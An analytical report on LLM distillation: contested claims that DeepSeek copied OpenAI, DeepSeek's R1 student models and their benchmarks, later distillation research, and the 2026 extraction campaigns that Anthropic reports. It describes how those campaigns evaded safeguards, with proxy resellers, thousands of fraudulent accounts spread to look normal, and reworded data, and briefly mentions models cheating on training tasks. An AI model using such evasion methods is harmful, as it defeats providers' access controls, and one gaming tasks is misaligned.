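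This is much more specific than anything OpenAI said in January 2025. It attributes the activity to employees and describes their methods, and deliberate concealment would suggest that they knew OpenAI would object. It also fits Anthropic's separate accusation, later that month, that DeepSeek had used Claude. But the passages that Reuters and Bloomberg quoted don't include sample prompts or the number of accounts or requests, and they don't trace any DeepSeek model's training data to OpenAI. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it charges for services that compete with free Chinese models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

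Others have treated the case against R1 as proven. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, responded to the memo by saying Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In written testimony to the committee that April, Mahmood, who has co-written work for the America First Policy Institute, stated as fact that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. He said a DeepSeek paper described using "external data", but the Nature supplement names only DeepSeek's own models as sources of R1's reasoning examples. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it "now clear" that engineering alone did not produce China's efficiency gains, but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign adds to a model's abilities. The continuing activity that OpenAI reported in 2026 makes earlier distillation more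 believable, but it is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1.

### Inferring training data from behavior

People without access to either company's records have looked for evidence in the models' outputs. Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This doesn't establish that DeepSeek collected outputs directly from OpenAI, because V3 could have learned the answer from the web. Since late 2022, people have posted many conversations in which a chatbot, asked what it is, replies that it is ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The ShareGPT conversations used for Vicuna were one such collection. A model trained on enough of these pages will give "ChatGPT" a high probability after "I am", even if its developer has never sent OpenAI a request.

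Developers correct a model that misidentifies itself by fine-tuning it on examples that give the right name, and DeepSeek lists "self-cognition" among the subjects of its fine-tuning data. If there are too few examples, or a user asks about the model's identity in an unexpected way, the model can still give the wrong name.

DeepSeek has not said what share of V3-Base's training data came from OpenAI's models. Even one token in a thousand would amount to about 15 billion tokens, three quarters the size of the fine-tuning set for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. That would be enough to affect the model's style as well as the name it gives for itself.

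Stylistic classifiers, programs trained to tell which model wrote a passage, run into the same difficulty. Given text from a model that wasn't in its training data, a classifier picks the most similar model that was, unless it is designed to allow the answer "none of these". A result of "OpenAI" means that the text resembles OpenAI's more than that of the other candidates. The resemblance could come from secret API use, from web pages in the training data, or from both companies rewarding their models for the same tidy lists and summaries. FDD mentions that some developers similarly suspected the updated R1 of mid-2025 of having learned from Google's Gemini.

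Close similarity between individual responses is also weak evidence when the responses are correct, because two models that solve the same equation should get the same answer. A shared mistake is stronger evidence, especially if it is unusual, but both models may have learned it from the same web page. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a provider plants in its outputs, could be harder to explain away if they appeared in another model's responses.

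How far any such clue should change one's mind follows from Bayes' rule. With D for deliberate distillation and E for the observed behavior:

P(D | E) / P(not D | E) = P(D) / P(not D) × P(E | D) / P(E | not D)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and so do 40 percent of models that merely trained on the recent web. The behavior is then 1.5 times as likely in a distilled model, so someone who began at even odds that V3 was distilled from ChatGPT should move only to 60 percent after seeing it. If V3 had appeared before ChatGPT's answers spread across the web, the second figure would have been close to zero and the behavior would have been nearly conclusive. The absence of the behavior would also be weak evidence, since a careful distiller would delete the word "ChatGPT" from its data before training.

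### Records that would settle the dispute

DeepSeek concedes that V3-Base trained on some text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek's employees deliberately gathered more of it through the API, and also that such material went into R1. Account records could prove that employees gathered the text, but not that it was used in R1.

DeepSeek had other reasons to query OpenAI's models automatically. In the Nature supplement, it reports testing GPT-4o on 366 competition problems with 16 attempts at each, nearly 6,000 requests for one comparison, and using GPT-4 Turbo as a judge on two benchmarks. It says access to o1's API was "challenging in mainland China", so it took o1's scores on standard benchmarks from official reports. But it also gives o1's results on its own safety questions, which means somebody had run o1 on them by the time the supplement appeared. OpenAI does not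 offer its services in China, so a Chinese company might go through an intermediary even for ordinary testing. The prompts would usually show whether the purpose was testing or distillation, because testing repeats a fixed set of known questions while distillation needs many varied ones.

| Question | Records needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Did the accounts belong to DeepSeek's staff? | Registration, payment and network data | OpenAI, Microsoft, the intermediaries |
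| What did they collect? | Prompts and responses, with dates | OpenAI |
| Did DeepSeek train on it? | Fine-tuning data, with the source of each example | DeepSeek |
| Did it improve the model? | Results of training with and without it | Nobody, unless DeepSeek ran the experiment |

An independent examiner could answer the third question by comparing the two companies' files, without showing either company the other's. DeepSeek already has a suitable method, which it uses to keep test questions out of its training data. It searches for any run of ten words or word pieces that also appears in a benchmark, and it removed about six million mathematics texts this way. The examiner could search DeepSeek's training data in the same way for responses that OpenAI sent to the suspect accounts. Short matches would occur by chance, but a match several paragraphs long, with a response that never appeared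 on the public web, would be very hard to explain except by use of the API. Finding no match would be less conclusive, because DeepSeek acknowledges that its search misses paraphrases, and a developer can easily have a model reword its data before training.

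## What small models learned from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which were existing Qwen or Llama models that it had fine-tuned on the examples it made for R1. They are much better evidence about distillation than the contested case of R1 itself, because nobody disputes who their teacher was and DeepSeek described their training data in some detail. They learned from text alone, as an API customer's model would, but that text included full reasoning traces, which OpenAI was already hiding from its customers.

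### How DeepSeek made the students

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a training set of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.31 billion tokens in all. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek discarded those that were wrong, mixed languages, or contained long, rambling paragraphs. Math and programming make up 92 percent of the tokens, and the natural sciences about 1 percent. DeepSeek trained each student on the set two or three times and did no reinforcement learning afterward, although it thought this could improve the students substantially.

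The table gives the results for the four Qwen students. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field score about 70 percent on it.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| V3-Base after the same fine-tuning | 671 billion | 78.1% | 95.4% | 71.2% |
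| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The second row, from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, is R1 just before its last round of reinforcement learning. It is a fairer comparison for the students than the finished R1 because it was trained on the same examples in the same way. The 32-billion-parameter student, with one twenty-first as many parameters, scored 5.5 points lower than that model on AIME and 9.1 points lower on GPQA. The intermediate version of R1 that generated the solutions scored 74.0 percent on AIME, only 1.4 points more than the same student.

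The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student saves mainly memory. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while the student uses all of its own, so the two need similar amounts of compute per token. The students that need much less compute are also much weaker, except on MATH-500, which is too easy to separate the models well. On GPQA, the smallest student does only a little better than guessing, which would score 25 percent.

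The students differ in their base models as well as in size. DeepSeek built the two smallest from math-specialized versions of Qwen, which may have helped them on AIME and hurt them on GPQA. The choice between Qwen and Llama also mattered. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 percent on AIME, less than the Qwen student with 32 billion.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

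DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the model with reinforcement learning on math, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step. LiveCodeBench, in the last column, is a set of programming problems.

| Training of the 32B Qwen base | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
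|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the R1 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The first model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model at the time, so DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was not unusually poor. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained with reinforcement learning need enormous compute and may still not match distilled ones. Its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed altogether because the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer.

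This was one run of one training method, and later methods might narrow the gap. It also compares two ways of catching up with existing models. DeepSeek added that going beyond existing abilities may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Someone had to train a model that could write R1's examples before smaller models could learn from them.

### What the fine-tuning cost

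At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the examples with the 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.31 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

Alibaba had pre-trained the base on about 18 trillion tokens, which took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

One pass over the data takes about 1/4,200 of the compute used in pre-training. DeepSeek made two or three passes, for a total of 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or between 1/2,100 and 1/1,400 of the pre-training compute.

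The reinforcement learning run probably took more compute than the distillation that outperformed it. It involved about 5.1 million attempts, and DeepSeek does not give their average length. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, about as long as the fine-tuning examples, the model generated about 26 billion tokens. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the run would have needed about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, around three or four times as many as the distillation.

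These sums cover only the cost of producing the student. They leave out the training of V3-Base and R1, failed experiments at DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the cost of running the student afterward. The student was cheap to produce because DeepSeek had already paid for the teacher and Alibaba had paid for the base model.

### From a thousand examples to a million

The R1 students don't show how many examples were needed. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to use as few as possible. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from math competitions, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's own chat version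 of the 32-billion-parameter model, took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 7 processor-hours.

| Model (all 32B) | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, taught by Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B, taught by R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
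| DeepSeek's student | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The researchers made the model think longer by stopping it from ending its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". The model then sometimes found its own mistake. The method takes more compute each time someone uses the model, but no extra training.

Even without that device, training on 1,000 examples produced about half the AIME gain that 800,000 did. The measurement is rough, since AIME has 30 problems and the s1 group scored one attempt at each. The model went from solving eight problems to solving fifteen. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000, while 1,000 picked at random did much worse. Only 53.6 percent of the traces in the final set reached the right answer, so 1,000 of them cannot have taught the model much mathematics. More likely they taught it to work at length and check itself,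 using mathematics it had learned in pre-training.

That would also explain why some abilities transferred better than others. DeepSeek's student closed 86 percent of the gap between Alibaba's chat model and R1 on AIME, but only 58 percent on GPQA, which depends more on scientific knowledge. The low share of science in DeepSeek's training examples may have contributed to the difference.

Smaller students seem to need much more data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose that data. In each, they changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests. The best and worst sources of programming questions produced students whose scores differed by 17.2 points. Mixing the top two programming sources worked better than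 mixing sixteen. They could also make a data set sixteen times larger by asking the teacher each question sixteen times. Filtering out doubtful answers did not help significantly, which agrees with the s1 result.

Guha and colleagues then scaled the best recipe up to 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in math. Their student averaged 55.3 percent on twelve tests, compared with 42.9 percent for DeepSeek's student of the same size. On AIME 2025, an exam held after R1's release, it scored 53.3 percent, compared with 38.0 percent for DeepSeek's. Its lead on GPQA is less certain. Guha and colleagues report a lead of 20.5 points, based on their own measurement of 33.2 percent for DeepSeek's student, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1 percent. With DeepSeek's figure, the lead would be under 5 points.

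A student trained on an earlier data set of 114,000 examples from the same project scored 29.3 percent on AIME 2024, while one trained on the 1.2 million examples scored 69.0 percent. Part of the improvement came from better questions and a different teacher, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of quantity alone. It does suggest that a developer's work on its own data can matter as much as access to a strong teacher.

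### Why the strongest teacher can be a poor one

Guha and colleagues had three models answer the same kind of math questions, trained the 7-billion-parameter student on each set of answers, and found that R1 was not the best teacher of the three.

| Teacher for math | Student's math average | Student's overall average |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 71.6% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 41.6% |
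| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | 49.0% | 30.6% |

QwQ-32B was the better teacher although R1 scores higher on several tests, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. QwQ-32B was also better for teaching programming.

One theoretical reason is what researchers call the capacity gap. A small model cannot reproduce all the distinctions a very large one makes, and training it to do so can take up capacity it needs for simpler ones. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study from Apple, found that the student's error first falls and then rises as the teacher grows, and it predicts a best teacher size for each student. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had already looked for such a rule by distilling teachers of different sizes and comparing the resulting students. Both studies concern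 the formal kind of distillation, and their formulas may not carry over to fine-tuning on written answers.

A strong teacher's written answers can also leave out steps that the student needs. Suppose a problem requires the factors of 2,021. A very capable model might write only "2,021 = 43 × 47", while a weaker one might write "2,021 = 45² − 2² = (45 − 2) × (45 + 2)". The second answer gives the student a method, whereas training on the first teaches it to state factors without working them out, and it will get them wrong for most other numbers.

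Unfamiliar wording is a third possible problem. In ordinary fine-tuning, each token adds the negative natural log of the probability the student gave it to the loss, so a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.7 and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. If the teacher's style is far from the student's, much of the training goes into changing how the student writes. QwQ-32B's answers may have been easier for the student to learn from because both models came from Alibaba.

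Guha and colleagues did not test which of these explanations is right. Being small does not by itself make a model a good teacher, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus is smaller than QwQ-32B and was the worst of the three. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Nathan Lambert writes that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have also struggled to switch to the most capable models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. A developer therefore has to find a suitable teacher by experiment rather than just buy answers from the top-ranked model.

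### On-policy distillation and longer tasks

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers, avoids some of these problems. For each token yₜ that the student writes, the training signal is

Aₜ = ln p(yₜ) − ln q(yₜ),

where p is the probability the teacher gives the token and q the student's own. If the student gave a token 10 percent and the teacher gives it 50, the signal is +1.6, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 20 percent and the teacher gives it 1, the signal is −3.0, and training makes it less likely. The student receives a correction at every token instead of one reward per answer.

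*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi and several universities, extended this to several teachers. The researchers started with one fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and used reinforcement learning to train separate copies to specialize in math, instruction following and software engineering. Then they trained the original model on its own answers, with the relevant specialist scoring each one. For comparison, they also trained the original model in two other ways, by fine-tuning it on text the specialists had written and by reinforcement learning on all three subjects together. The table gives the share of the gap between the original model and each specialist that each method closed.

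| Method | Math | Following instructions | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 81% | 101% | 65% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 89% | 91% | 84% |
| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The first row is the closest to what an outside customer can do. The student there was weakest at software engineering, which was tested with SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real faults in existing programs. The student and its teachers had the same size and origin, so a capacity gap cannot explain the result. A likelier cause is the number of steps involved. To repair a program, a model reads files, makes a change, runs tests and decides what to do next. Each decision affects what it sees afterward, so its errors have many chances to compound.

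On-policy distillation was also faster. It leveled off close to the specialists after about 25,000 to 30,000 attempts in instruction following and software engineering, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject to get near the same level. Those figures don't include the training of the specialists. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes Xiaomi's use of the same method for a model with 309 billion parameters, which matched or beat its specialists on five of seven tests.

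An API customer can't copy this method without the teacher's probabilities. Ma and colleagues also found that using teachers trained from the same starting model as the student was critical for stable training. The method therefore helps a developer combine abilities it has already produced by reinforcement learning, but is much less useful for acquiring them from a competitor.

There is still little evidence on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes on-policy distillation as largely unexplored for such tasks and notes that a student with a single teacher inherits the teacher's errors. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which compares small models on nine agent benchmarks, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 0.5 percent, while Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a later model of similar size,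 averaged 26.0 percent.

The failure is unsurprising because nearly all of DeepSeek's examples consisted of one question and one answer, and R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators when DeepSeek released it. A student model that solves more than half of the problems on a competition math exam may have learned almost nothing about working as an agent. Skills also transfer poorly between agent tasks when training is narrow. Another model in the comparison, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-8B, solved 37.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified but 0.7 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

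### What reinforcement learning still has to supply

R1's own development suggests how much worked examples and reinforcement learning each contribute. V3-Base began at 15.6 percent on AIME. Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked solutions raised its score to 59.0 percent, reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0, and the remaining stages brought it to 79.8. Fine-tuning on so few examples takes little compute, but the solutions came from R1-Zero, which had needed millions of attempts to learn to write them. A developer that could buy comparable solutions would avoid that earlier training but would still have to do the later reinforcement learning.

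Distilled students also benefit from further training. The comparison by Guha and colleagues includes AceReason and Skywork-OR1, which other groups made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. They averaged 52.9 and 51.6 percent, about 10 and 9 points more than the student. Guha and colleagues' own model, trained without reinforcement learning, scored slightly higher than both, so at this size better examples helped as much as reinforcement learning did.

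Lambert thinks that examples from a stronger model now account for a shrinking part of an open model's final performance. He writes that developers mostly use them in supervised fine-tuning, with around a million prompts, to start a behavior that they then develop with more data and extensive reinforcement learning. He expects the largest benefit when a developer moves into a new area, such as the research-level physics problems of the CritPt benchmark, on which American models are far ahead. Finding good prompts is often harder than getting the answers. Developers also need the teacher's reasoning with each answer, which they can only get by working around the API's intended behavior. Lambert does not quantify any of these claims.

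Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra took a similar view in June 2026. Millidge describes distilled data as a "cold start" that lets a model solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to begin. A developer without a teacher model could have its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the successful attempts, and repeat. This wastes compute, but it works, and Millidge says that getting started is rarely the bottleneck. It is harder to build varied training tasks that a model cannot pass by cheating, and a teacher's answers do not supply those tasks. Millidge and Lambert both know the practice first-hand, but they also have a stake in it, since they work for organizations that train on other models' outputs.

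In DeepSeek's experiments, a large model learned to reason well without a teacher, but a smaller one did much better with one. R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, reached 77.9 percent on AIME without any worked examples in its later training. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, trained the same way, reached only 47.0 percent, far below its score after training on R1's outputs. Both experiments used problems whose answers a program can check. Where answers can't be checked automatically, a developer may depend on a stronger model for longer.

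### Epoch AI's estimate of the compute multiplier

A compute multiplier expresses such gains as a single number. If a model needs 4 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain score without distillation and 10²⁴ with it, the multiplier is 4. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated this multiplier for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. It concluded that distilling the leaders' models probably narrows the gap several-fold but does not close it, and called this a weak guess based on patchy evidence.

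Epoch AI first looked at the models distilled from R1. On MATH, a distilled Qwen model does as well as ordinary models trained with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On GPQA, it matches models trained with only several times more. Epoch AI took this difference as a warning against relying on any one benchmark, and looked for cases in which a model had kept about 95 percent of its teacher's performance over a broad range of tasks. Even the largest distilled Qwen model falls short of that standard, since it kept 97 percent of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 91 percent on AIME and 87 percent on GPQA.

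For a broader comparison, Epoch AI used Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, whose training included distillation. Epoch AI says that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's own paper, more modestly describes the model as close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and as narrowing the gap to the best open-weight models. At equal size, a sixth of the tokens means a sixth of the pre-training compute, but the institute also changed much else, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Alibaba also used models to prepare Qwen3's data, so this isn't a clean comparison of models with and without distillation.

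The last piece of evidence was OpenAI's "mini" models. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But OpenAI has not published the sizes, and because it owns both models, it can train the student on the teacher's full probabilities. Votes are also a poor measure of ability, as the ChatGPT imitations of 2023 demonstrated. Epoch AI notes that the mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling a lot of knowledge. DeepSeek's published results don't show whether its students have the same weakness, because none of the tests measures recall of obscure facts.

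DeepSeek describes only supervised fine-tuning of the R1 students on written examples, so their gains came through text, which is all an outside customer can get. In one respect this makes them stronger evidence than Epoch AI assumed, because its article says the students had access to the teacher's token probabilities.

The multiplier also depends on which part of the training distillation replaces. Suppose that a developer keeps its base model the same size and uses a teacher only to shorten the training that follows. If that later training takes a share f of all the compute, and distillation makes it k times cheaper, then

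multiplier = 1 / (1 − f + f/k).

According to DeepSeek, turning V3-Base into R1 took about 5 percent of the total processor-hours. Even if a teacher had eliminated that work, the multiplier for the finished model would have been only 1.05. Distillation can reduce the compute for the final training run several-fold only if it lets a smaller or less thoroughly pre-trained base model match a better one, and the R1 students' results suggest that this happens more in math than in science. The formula leaves out failed experiments, where a teacher might reduce a developer's compute use much more.

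As developers devote more compute to reinforcement learning, f rises. If f reached half of all training compute, a teacher that cut the compute needed for this stage tenfold would bring the multiplier to 1.8. But Epoch AI doubts that distillation can replace this stage, and expects companies with little compute to need their own reinforcement learning for reasoning across a wide range of tasks.

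## The campaigns reported by Anthropic and Google in 2026

DeepSeek trained its small R1 models on about 800,000 examples it had made itself. In 2026, Google and Anthropic reported attempts by outsiders to collect similar material from American models, in some cases on a far larger scale. Anthropic attributes roughly 190 million exchanges (each a request and its response) with its Claude models to five Chinese companies in the spring and summer alone. Almost all the figures in these disclosures are Anthropic's own counts, and it has not published the records behind them.

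### From February to September

Google reported first, in February, when its Threat Intelligence Group said that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini models, apparently to copy their reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not name the organization responsible, so its report is evidence that such campaigns happen but not that any particular company runs them.

On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three used proxy services, which resell access and hide the user's identity. MiniMax made about four fifths of the exchanges and targeted programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, targeted these too,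 along with data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek, which made under 1 percent of the exchanges, sought step-by-step reasoning, grades that could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and politically safe answers on subjects such as dissidents and party leaders.

Anthropic next accused Alibaba in a June 10 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, cited a copy of the letter in which Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Anthropic called it the largest known campaign of its kind against the company. The campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according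 to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, is the most detailed disclosure. It covers seven companies, including all four that Anthropic had already accused, and gives exchange counts for five of the seven.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Abilities or uses sought |
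|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February** | | | | |
| DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | not given | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | hundreds | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | not given | Agentic coding, tool use |
| **June** | | | | |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
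| **September** | | | | |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, answers for its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given | Reasoning, answers for its own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, data cleaning, grading, cybersecurity |
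| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Coding sessions, data cleaning, grading |

Alibaba made about four fifths of the exchanges counted in September. But the counts cover such different lengths of time that the totals are a poor guide to how intensively each company used Claude. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months.

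The September report has no exchange counts for SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, leaving out even MiniMax's own. Anthropic took this as evidence that MiniMax wanted to harvest the exchanges for training. That is plausible, but a reseller could also leave out Chinese models because Chinese customers can get them elsewhere.

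### Two figures for Alibaba

Anthropic has not explained how the 28.8 million exchanges it reported in June relate to the 151 million it reported in September. The two figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

The June figure covers 45 days and averages 640,000 exchanges a day. The September figure covers up to 92 days and averages at least 1.6 million a day. If Alibaba spread its exchanges evenly over the first period, about 23 million took place between May 1 and June 5. That leaves 128 million for the eight weeks from June 6 to the end of July, or 2.3 million a day. Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, so growth alone could explain the higher figure only if Alibaba averaged roughly three quarters of its peak for all eight weeks.

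Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter. Its September report describes two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. If Anthropic had not yet connected some accounts to Alibaba in June, their exchanges from May would appear only in the September total. The account numbers are also hard to reconcile, because the letter mentions almost 25,000 accounts and the September report doesn't give the size of the second pool.

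### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. For the February cases, it cites IP addresses, request metadata (technical information that accompanies a request), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical, synchronized patterns. This suggests a single operator, but a large reseller's accounts could look much the same. To link the accounts to DeepSeek, Anthropic used metadata, which it says led to particular researchers there. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap.

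The content of the requests helped to distinguish distillation from ordinary use. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on a request that would be unremarkable on its own, such as one for an expert analysis of some data, all targeting the same narrow skill.

The number of requests from each account doesn't always reveal a campaign. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each active account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, far more than a person would type. But in one set of requests that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, 5,380 accounts made almost 300,000 requests in ten days, fewer than six per account per day. Each of those accounts might have looked normal on its own, so Anthropic had to find the connections between them.

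In some cases, Anthropic could also see what happened to the outputs afterward, because the companies used Claude for their own engineering. SenseTime used it to write distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop training infrastructure. Such requests can reveal code, file names and plans, which may be how Anthropic knows that Alibaba converted Claude's responses into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This claim is more specific than OpenAI's public claims about DeepSeek because it connects the collected outputs to named models. But Anthropic does not show the code or say how much the data improved those models.

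Outsiders cannot check the attributions, or how Anthropic divided traffic among companies that used the same resellers, without the account records, the metadata and the partners' reports. In February Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A mistake in dividing the traffic could inflate one company's total and reduce another's.

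It is also unclear what Anthropic counted as distillation. An engineer in Hangzhou who asks Claude to fix a bug breaks Anthropic's rules but may not intend to train a model on the answer. Anthropic describes Alibaba's use of Claude for research and development separately from its distillation, but does not say whether the 151 million includes both. The totals could also understate distillation, because they cover only what Anthropic detected.

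Anthropic had its own interests in making the accusations. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond with export controls on advanced computing, and the company was preparing to go public at a possible valuation of $1 trillion. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, how the Alibaba accusation would affect the sale. Ritter thought it could make Anthropic look strategically important, but that investors' doubts about its future profits would probably matter more, which suggests the accusation could hurt the sale.

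### MiniMax's switch to a new model

MiniMax is the clearest case of a company adjusting its requests as Claude changed. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic had detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could observe the campaign from data generation through launch.

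If the purpose was distillation, the speed suggests that MiniMax had an automated system that could switch to a new teacher with little preparation. It also suggests that the company was willing to switch before it had time to test the new model thoroughly as a teacher, although the strongest model is not always the best one to learn from. MiniMax could have compared the two models by sending only part of its traffic to the new one, but Anthropic does not say whether it did.

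A quick switch is weak evidence of distillation on its own, because programmers also move to a new model as soon as it comes out. The shell company that Anthropic described in September is a reason to take this objection seriously. If some of the 13 million exchanges came from customers of a MiniMax proxy service, those customers may have chosen the new model themselves. MiniMax could still have saved their exchanges for training, but it would not have written the requests or planned the switch. Anthropic does not say whether the shell company was operating at the time or carried any of that traffic.

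### Customers whose requests went to Claude

Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot would pass a customer's Kimi request to Claude and return Claude's answer as if Kimi had written it. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them to prepare training data. The almost 300,000 requests from 5,380 accounts were forwarded in this way, and most went to Opus, Anthropic's larger class of model.

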